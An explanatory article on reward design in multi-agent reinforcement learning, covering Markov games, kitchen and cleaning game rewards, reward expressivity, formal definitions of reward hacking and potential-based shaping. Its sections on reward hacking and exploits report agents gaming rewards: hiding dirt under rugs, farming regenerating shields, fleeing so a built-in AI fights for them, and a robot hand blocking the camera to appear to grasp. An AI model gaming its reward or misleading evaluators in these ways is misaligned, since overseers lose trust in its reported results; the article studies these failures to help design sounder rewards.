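# Hand-set and learned rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

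## What a reward function does when several agents learn at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, without being shown which actions are right. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a car in simulated traffic or a character in a video game. After each step, every agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and it is the designer's main influence on what the agents do.

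The designer of a reward function for a single agent has to decide which events to reward and by how much. When several agents learn at once, the designer must also decide which agents receive each reward, and a reward that suits one agent can interfere with what another learns.

### Policies, returns and Markov games

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out a probability for each available action. Training runs in episodes, each a limited stretch of play, and learning aims to raise the agent's return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

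G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives 100 steps from now adds only about 7.3 to the return. Discounting therefore reduces the incentive to pursue any payoff that needs long preparation.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies only two changes from the single-agent model. The single action and the single reward each become a list with one entry per agent. In many environments, each agent also sees only part of the state and has to act on that.

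Under a team reward, every agent receives the same number. Under opposed rewards, one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Under individual rewards, each agent receives its own number, and these may agree at one moment and conflict at the next. A team reward ranks all joint behaviour on one scale, so a best joint policy exists. Individual rewards generally give no such ranking, because what is best for one agent may be bad for another. Designers often choose a team reward for the more practical reason that scoring the whole group can be trivial where scoring each member's share is hard, as Huh and Mohapatra (2023) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

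### Two cooks in a kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has become a common test bed for teamwork. Two cooks share a small grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 steps for it to cook. A cook then fetches a dish, fills it with the soup and carries it to the serving counter. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 steps.

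Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, gives the default rewards for the kitchen in JaxMARL, a software library of multi-agent environments:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a dish | 20 | Both cooks, as a team reward |
| Placing an ingredient in a pot | 3 | The cook who did it |
| Picking up a dish when one is needed | 3 | The cook who did it |
| Picking up a cooked soup | 5 | The cook who did it |

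One soup thus pays 17 points along the way (three ingredients, a dish and the soup itself) and 20 on delivery.

Two different quantities are at work in this table. The task metric is the measure by which the designer judges the finished behaviour, and in the kitchen it counts deliveries and nothing else. The training reward is what the agents actually learn from, and it includes the other 17 points. For each agent *i* it has the form

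training rewardᵢ = task reward + λ × added rewardᵢ

where λ sets the weight of the additions. Urgun scored every trained team on the task reward alone, whatever had gone into its training. The same split appears in SMAX, a simulated combat game that Urgun also used, where the task metric is the share of battles won and the built-in additions reward damage to the enemy. If the cooks fill pots and lift out soups but leave them all on the counter, their training reward rises while the task metric stays at zero, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

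A training reward specifies the goal, guides learning towards it, and divides credit among the agents, whether or not the designer considered how credit would be divided. In the kitchen, the 20 points specify the goal, and the smaller rewards of 3, 3 and 5 points guide learning. Suppose one cook places all three onions and the other fetches the dish, lifts out the soup and serves it. Before discounting, the first cook collects 29 points and the second 28. If the first cook instead does everything while the second stands in a corner, the first collects 37 and the second still collects 20. Working out which agent and which action brought about a result is called credit assignment, and a pure team reward leaves all of it to the learning algorithm. A difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had without the agent's contribution, so the idle cook would get nothing.

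The jobs interfere with one another because any number a designer adds to guide the agents also changes, at least slightly, what they learn to maximise. Additions derived from a potential, a number assigned to each state, avoid this under certain conditions. The kitchen's fixed rewards for each event are not guaranteed to avoid it.

Designers accept the risk because the task reward is usually sparse, or zero on almost every step. A first delivery takes nine correct interactions in a workable order, with walking and waiting in between, and the cooks have no reward to learn from until they happen to complete the whole sequence. A dense reward gives a signal at many points in that sequence. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, compared the two in the same kitchen. On a layout named Coordination Ring, where the cooks must circulate through a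 loop of corridor without blocking each other, teams that learned from deliveries alone made 0.15 deliveries per 200-step episode. Teams that also received intermediate rewards, written by a language model, made 7.65. In the more compact Cramped Room, teams made 7.40 deliveries with the sparse reward and 9.40 with the dense one, so a sparse reward can be enough where success comes easily. These figures probably overstate the dense reward's advantage somewhat, because training was short and Urgun and Gungor had picked the winning reward from several candidates on this same score.

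Carroll and colleagues had also added intermediate rewards to speed up training. They reduced these linearly to zero, so by the end their cooks were learning only from the reward for deliveries.

### Why the environment shifts

Single-agent learning algorithms assume that the environment follows fixed rules. An action that led to a good result yesterday should, on average, lead to one tomorrow. For an agent among other learners this does not hold, because the others are part of its environment. With two agents, the chance that agent 1 reaches state s′ by taking action a₁ in state s is

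P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over agent 2's possible actions and π₂ is agent 2's policy. The physics of the kitchen, P, stays the same throughout. But π₂ changes with every update to agent 2, and so P₁ changes too. Early in training, a third onion in the pot is worth little to the first cook beyond its 3 points, because the partner wanders about and the soup goes nowhere. Once the partner has learned to serve, the same onion leads to 20 points. No one has touched the reward function. From one player's side, as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the other's learning shows up as a non-stationary environment.

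If the other agents' policies were fixed, agent 1 would face an ordinary single-agent problem, and the usual convergence guarantees would apply. Garrido-Merchán shows that this equivalence is exact, but that its one condition, fixed policies, never holds when the agents learn simultaneously. Stored experience also becomes outdated, since it records how the other agents behaved under policies they no longer follow.

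Agents can settle on a poor outcome even when they share a team reward. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which two agents with a shared reward each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first they get 10, if both choose the second 6, and if both choose the third 4. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they get −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While the partner is still choosing at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Each agent therefore learns to prefer the third action, and the pair settles on a reward of 4 when 10 was available. The reward function described the goal correctly, but the partner's behaviour during learning misled each agent.

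Checking each agent's reward separately is not enough, because what an agent learns from a given reward depends on what the other agents have learned so far from theirs.

### A game about cleaning

The two cooks have the same goal, but individual rewards can set agents against each other, as a game with a single decision shows. Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to clean a shared space. Cleaning takes 3 points from the cleaner and gives each agent 2. If both clean, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets −1 and the other gets 2. If nobody cleans, both get 0.

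Whatever B does, A gets one more point by not cleaning, and the same is true for B, so neither cleans. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. If one agent started cleaning while the other did not, its reward would drop from 0 to −1. This is the game's only equilibrium, even though both agents would be better off if both cleaned.

In a social dilemma, each agent does best by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Leibo and colleagues use a standard test with four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating alone, and T for defecting against a cooperator. The test requires R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear). The cleaning game has R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 2, so it meets every condition, including both greed and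 fear. Because T > R > P > S, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*).

Definitions of a social dilemma vary, however. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) counts a Markov game as one whenever its worst Nash equilibrium has a lower total return than the best joint policy. The cleaning game meets this definition, with a total of 0 against a possible 2. So does Garrido-Merchán's three-action game, where settling on 4 is also an equilibrium, even though its players have no conflict of interest. The difference matters for reward design because players need better coordination in the three-action game and different incentives in the cleaning game.

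The designer can change those incentives without changing the rules of the game. The table lists A's training reward, then B's, when each agent learns from its own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, or its own payoff minus the other's.

| What happens | Individual (own payoff) | Team (sum) | Opposed (own minus other's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only A cleans | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
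| Only B cleans | 2, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, −3 |
| Nobody cleans | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The physical situation is the same under all three reward schemes. Cleaning always lowers an agent's reward by 1 point under individual rewards and by 3 under opposed rewards. Under the team reward, cleaning always raises the agent's reward by 1, so both agents clean.

Researchers usually study this conflict in a larger game, Cleanup. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes it as a grid with a river that gathers waste and an orchard where apples regrow only while the river is clean enough. Agents earn their rewards from apples, but cleaning the river takes time away from harvesting. Because no single action in such a game counts as cooperating, Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. They measure R, P, S and T by having cooperative and defecting policies play each other and recording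 the returns. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier AI models in a five-agent version of Cleanup, and none of them fully resolved the dilemma. One agent's stated reason for its choice was "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

### Who sets the numbers

The numbers 3, 3 and 5 are a designer's choice rather than a consequence of the kitchen's rules, and not all designers choose the same ones. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses the same 3 for a dish and 5 for a soup, while *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) gives 1 point for each tomato in the pot, with the same shared 20 for a delivery. Designers also disagree on how long the added rewards should last. Carroll and colleagues faded theirs out, whereas Urgun kept them at full weight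 throughout training.

These rewards are hand-set, meaning that a person chose the terms and their weights. An algorithm can make that choice instead, and the result is called a learned reward. The algorithm may adjust the weights during training, evolve reward functions over many generations, or have a language model write the reward as a program and keep the version that works best. Any such algorithm needs a score to judge its proposals, called the outer objective, and a person still has to supply it. For the kitchen, delivery points are the obvious candidate. For the cleaning game, someone must first decide whether to count the total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off agent, or something else.

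## Stating the objective, and how hand-written rewards miss it

Before choosing rewards, the designer has to decide what counts as success. In the kitchen, success is the number of deliveries. It is harder to define for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Someone has to combine these into one number, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would each weigh them differently.

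*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure in which the designer lists every objective and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, and "drive smoothly" is a way of keeping passengers comfortable. The designer then gives each basic objective a measurable stand-in, such as trip duration in seconds or a satisfaction score. The training reward is a weighted sum of the measurements the designer keeps. If agents could game one measurement, Shi and Knox advise adding others so that it is hard to game them all at once. They support the procedure with proofs but did not test it with designers.

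With several agents, the designer also has to decide whether it matters how the benefits are shared among them. Some answers cannot be written as a sum of rewards.

### What a reward can express

Most learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number of this sort. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis by treating a task as a set of acceptable policies. They proved that for some pairs of environment and task, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

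One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so a policy that uses the same action in both states is also optimal, although the designer ruled it out. The same problem arises for two agents when each earns rewards only for its own actions. Suppose the designer wants one cook to handle onions and the other to serve, and does not mind which cook does which. For both arrangements to be optimal, each cook must earn the same reward for either job, so two cooks on onions score just as well. A reward that depends on the joint action solves this, for instance by rewarding the team only when the cooks do different jobs.

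In another example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must then keep going that way. Its position does not show which way it was going, so no Markov reward can single out the four acceptable policies. The usual remedy is to add memory. A reward machine does this with a small finite-state machine that tracks the relevant history and sets the reward accordingly. In the mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent earns 1 for reaching the marketplace if it has collected gold, 1.1 if it has collected platinum, and nothing if it did things in the wrong order. Standard algorithms work again once the agent can observe the machine's state. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can and more, according to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

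Memory does not help with every objective. In the cleaning game, if only one agent cleans, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. Suppose the designer's metric is the expected payoff of the worse-off agent. If the same agent always cleans, this is −1. If the agents toss a coin to decide who cleans, each expects 0.5, which is better. But under any training reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the returns of the two fixed arrangements, so it can never be higher than both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that single-number Markov rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve attitudes to risk, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

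How much this matters in practice is disputed. Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples asks for a reward that separates two policies which differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Few designers would need that distinction. Bowling and colleagues also worked out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. According to the summary in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), these are exactly the preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how preferences behave over time. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for designers whose preferences satisfy all five axioms. As the coin toss shows, a designer who cares about the worse-off agent's expected payoff violates the independence axiom, which is one of the standard four.

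For small environments whose rules are fully known, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but few multi-agent environments are small enough for it. They show, probably more importantly for designers, that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A reward that is right for one kitchen layout may therefore be wrong for another.

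### A definition of reward hacking

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer may write a different one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward that agents train on the proxy and the one the designer cares about the true reward. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

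J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement during training but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. If one list scores higher than another on this proxy, it includes at least one more of the rewarded rooms, so its true reward is at least as high even if it leaves out the kitchen.

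The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose it stops cleaning the kitchen, still always cleans the attic, and now cleans the bedroom half the time. Its proxy return rises from 1 to 1.5, while its true return falls from 2 to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if the two rank every policy in the same order. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an episode. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. For any policy π, a coin toss between the best and worst policies, with the right odds, matches π's proxy return, and possibly different odds match its true return. If the two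 odds differ, odds halfway between them give a policy that beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. The odds must therefore be the same for every π, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike. They also extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state. It still holds when policies with a low proxy return are excluded, or when only nearly deterministic policies are considered.

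These results are about single agents, but they also apply to each member of a team while its partners' policies stay fixed. They show only that hacking is possible, because training may never come near the two policies that make a pair of rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same objection and calls for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and specifies how low the true reward must fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to only two policies, the trained one and a reference, where a guarantee is possible. In an earlier study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

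Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small case where the gap can be measured exactly. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid could carry four patches of dirt to a bin or hide them under rugs, and its training reward counted the cells that a sensor read as clean. A hand-coded policy that hid all the dirt scored 24.0 and an honest one averaged 23.9, so the reward did not favour real cleaning. The trained agent scored 23 and never took any dirt to the bin. When Osei penalised hiding dirt and failing to deliver it, the agent delivered two of the four patches. This agent also had demonstrations of honest cleaning and more training, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

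### How experts choose the numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In this process, the practitioner writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the numbers and trains again. Booth and colleagues asked whether a reward designed this way suits the task or only the algorithm used to test it.

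Hungry Thirsty is a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. The task metric is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

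Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 of these reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by the task metric, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, where a value close to 1 would mean that the same rewards did well both times. One reward function scored at least 86,000 in total over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but at most about 20,000 with 0.99.

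Many of those 5,196 rewards were arbitrary combinations that no one would choose, which may have lowered the correlations. The next experiment avoided this problem by using 107 reward functions written by experts, all of which encoded the task correctly in easy layouts. Across pairs of four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function averaged 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. The task metric itself was the best reward for A2C and a third algorithm, PPO.

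Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people spend an hour each on the same task, choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They called the participants experts, although 7 were advanced undergraduates. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task metric, yet 97% of participants added something to it. The final rewards led to the right optimal policy in 83% of cases when food and water were close together, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

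Most of these mistakes came from treating rewards as a ranking. In the interviews, 83% of participants described ranking the four conditions by how good each was and giving the better ones higher numbers. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The ranking is reasonable, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so its optimal policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, which means it receives 0.3 a step while hungry. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

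Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. Booth and colleagues count a participant as overfitting if they discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not rerun the participant's own algorithm, so the final choice may still have been the best one for that algorithm. The evidence also comes from one simple grid world with one agent. With several agents, a reward can also be overfitted to how the partners learn, so the problem is probably at least as bad.

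They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable part of the learning method. The designer can then tune the training reward without changing the task metric.

### Eight checks before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that let a designer find some errors in a reward without training anything. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

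| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to do the task, as opposed to its outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
| Preference mismatch | A higher return for behaviour that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | A return that makes unacceptable risks worth taking |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the agent learns because the reward pays for it |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward |
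| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Rewards tuned until the agent performs well |
| Incomplete description | No record of the discount factor, the time step or when episodes end |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published work on autonomous driving. Of 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. To test for a preference mismatch, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions with enough detail for the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return.

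The kitchen's default reward fails the same test. A soup that is cooked and served earns the two cooks 57 points in total, 17 for the steps before serving and 20 to each cook for serving it. A soup lifted out of the pot and left on the counter earns 17. Four abandoned soups therefore earn 68 points, more than one served soup, though they are worth nothing on the task metric. The flaw may never show up in training, because a cook holding a soup still gains by serving it.

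The check on risk tolerance asks how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −90 and staying parked earns 0. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking have equal returns when

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. That is nine completed trips and one half-trip for each crash, or one crash every 95 km. The penalty sounds severe, but any car that crashes less often than that is worth driving under this reward. To demand 100,000 km between crashes, it would have to be roughly −100,000.

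When Knox and colleagues did this for the nine published rewards, none required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver has. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. Small penalties can also be practical, because an agent that is still learning may respond to a large one by staying still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

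The checks are easy to run, but a person has to think of the right behaviours to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that in a domain as complex as driving, nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour. With several agents, there are even more behaviours to compare, because each agent's options have to be combined with every other agent's.

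### Exploits found by several agents

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, many first-hand, of AI systems that surprised their developers. Several of the accounts involve multiple agents.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a combat test in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units' health or shields, but one type of enemy has shields that regenerate. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again, collecting the reward each time. Shaping rewards derived from a potential would have cancelled the gain from this loop.

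Even without the shaping, agents in early experiments learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. Rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight. Matching the reward to the task metric did not prevent this because the fault was in the environment, where the researchers fixed it.

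A simulated game of hide-and-seek had similar faults. Two teams trained against each other in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The space originally had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, as the researchers had hoped. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the wall by hitting a corner at the right angle. Each team's progress led the other to search for new strategies, so an environment that had seemed sound earlier in training could still contain exploits.

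Agents can also exploit a reward together. In the PAIRED method, one agent designs challenges for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which is meant to produce challenges that are hard but possible. In a robot-control version, the designer pushed the protagonist with strong forces and made the antagonist's task easy. The gap in scores grew, but the protagonist learned nothing useful. The researchers never fully established how the designer told the two apart. Any reward based on a comparison between agents carries this risk if one of them can influence the comparison.

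Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such exploits are. In most of the cases, the reward kept rising as it should, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they looked at what the agents were doing.

### Inferring the objective from people

If nobody can write the objective down, the designer can try to infer it from what people do or prefer. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer searches for a reward under which people's demonstrations would be close to optimal. In other methods, a person watches two recordings and says which is better.

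Shi and Knox use comparisons to set the weights in their weighted sum. Suppose a passenger accepts a trip 10 minutes longer in exchange for a 2-point gain in comfort. Then 2 points of comfort must outweigh 10 minutes, which rules out every set of weights where they don't. The method chooses each question to rule out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. However, it relies on the person answering consistently, because a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct weights.

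People can also judge only what they see. In one example from Dharna and colleagues' collection, a robot hand was trained to grasp objects using human comparisons of video clips. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Inverse reward design treats a hand-set reward as evidence about what the designer wants and infers the true reward from it. The approach suits the errors that Booth and colleagues observed. One of their participants wrote a reward that worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. That reward is wrong if taken literally, but a method that assumes the participant had the easy layouts in mind can still infer a good deal about the goal from it.

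Demonstrations by a group are harder to interpret, because the same action can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate someone else. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving each of *n* agents its own reward rᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' own rewards)

A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent with a negative λ gains from others' losses. If one cook keeps handing dishes to another, it may like handing over dishes or it may care about the other cook's success, and watching this pair alone may never show which. A new partner who has no use for dishes would reveal the difference, because the first cook would stop only if it wanted to help. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching agents in different groups can identify their own rewards up to a constant,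 if the groups behave differently enough. In the best case, one extra agent and three groups are enough. The proofs assume that agents know each other's rewards, are equally altruistic towards everyone and have settled into an equilibrium. People who have just met may satisfy none of these conditions.

Comparisons of joint behaviour have a similar gap. If a person prefers recording A of two cooks to recording B, and the reward being fitted is the sum of a part for each cook, the answer establishes only that

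r₁(A) + r₂(A) > r₁(B) + r₂(B)

Either cook may have been responsible for the difference, and one of them may have done worse in A. More comparisons of this kind improve the estimate of the team reward but don't show how to divide it between the cooks. Asking about each cook separately would help, but the person would then have to judge whether a cook who stood still was idle or sensibly keeping out of the way, which depends on what the other cook was about to do.

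## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the game

When the task reward is sparse, designers usually add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning. The kitchen's points for ingredients, dishes and soups are the simplest kind, fixed rewards for particular events. Such rewards can change which policy is best, as a small change to the kitchen's rules shows.

### A loop that pays better than cooking

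The default rules give 3 points for picking up a dish only when the kitchen needs one. If the designer drops that condition, a cook can repeatedly pick up a dish and put it down, earning 3 points every two steps, or 1.5 per step. A cook who makes soup might add one onion (3 points), fetch a dish (3), lift out the soup (5) and serve it (20). If this takes 25 steps, the cook earns 31 points, or 1.24 per step. The cook who never delivers a soup therefore earns more per step.

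Discounting does not fix the problem. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 151 points from the start, while repeated deliveries are worth at most 140, even if all 31 points arrived at the beginning of each 25-step cycle. Without discounting, raising the delivery reward above 26.5 points would make this loop worth less than delivering, but the designer would have to find every other loop too.

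Trained agents do find such loops. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never reached it. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated.

### Why potentials cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that makes all such loops worthless at once. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

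F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent learns with.

Let the potential be 3 whenever the cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, picking up a dish gives a reward of 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. Putting it down on the next step gives 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is worth −2.97 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel. If the cook carries the dish before putting it down, each step of carrying gives 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. These small penalties offset the heavier discounting of the later −3, so the total is still zero.

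The same cancellation happens along any path. The discounted shaping rewards for the first three steps are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. The shaped reward therefore ranks all policies exactly as the task reward does, so it passes even the strict test for reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues.

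In the default kitchen, agents earn more for leaving four soups on the counter than for serving one. If a potential replaced the fixed rewards, the intermediate points for unserved soups would be temporary and add up to zero, as long as the potential returned to zero at the end of the episode.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other shaping reward for moving between states is safe in every environment. If a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, it gives two routes between the same states discounted totals that differ by some amount Δ. In an environment where the route with the lower shaping total earns Δ/2 more task reward, an unshaped agent prefers that route but a shaped agent prefers the other. The kitchen's fixed rewards are not a difference of potentials, so they would mislead agents in some environment, though not necessarily in this kitchen.

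### Choosing a potential

Every potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some guide learning much better than others. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential. This value is the return an agent can expect from that state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to plan ahead. But the designer doesn't know these values before training and has to estimate them.

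Klassen's (2016) lecture on Ng and colleagues' work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how they chose the potential in two tests. In the first, an agent crossed a grid and lost 1 point per step, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. Ng and colleagues roughly estimated the points still to be lost as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that estimate. In the second, harder test, the agent had to collect four flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. The kitchen resembles this second test, so its potential could rise with every onion in the pot, again when a cook holds a dish for a soup that needs one, and again when the soup is out of the pot.

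A potential is, in effect, a first guess about how good each state is. Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table, which usually starts at zero. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping leads to the same updates as starting the table at Φ(s) without shaping. The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions only by comparing the estimates within a state, as most simple exploration rules do.

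This equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks. Adding a constant c to every potential changes each step's reward by (γ − 1)c. In a task without an end, this shifts every policy's return equally, so in theory it should make no difference. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports experiments with deep networks in which such a shift made shaping measurably more effective.

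### Several agents and their equilibria

When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the natural goal is to preserve the game's Nash equilibria rather than a single best policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proved this and the converse, that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some game. Each agent may have its own potential, Φᵢ.

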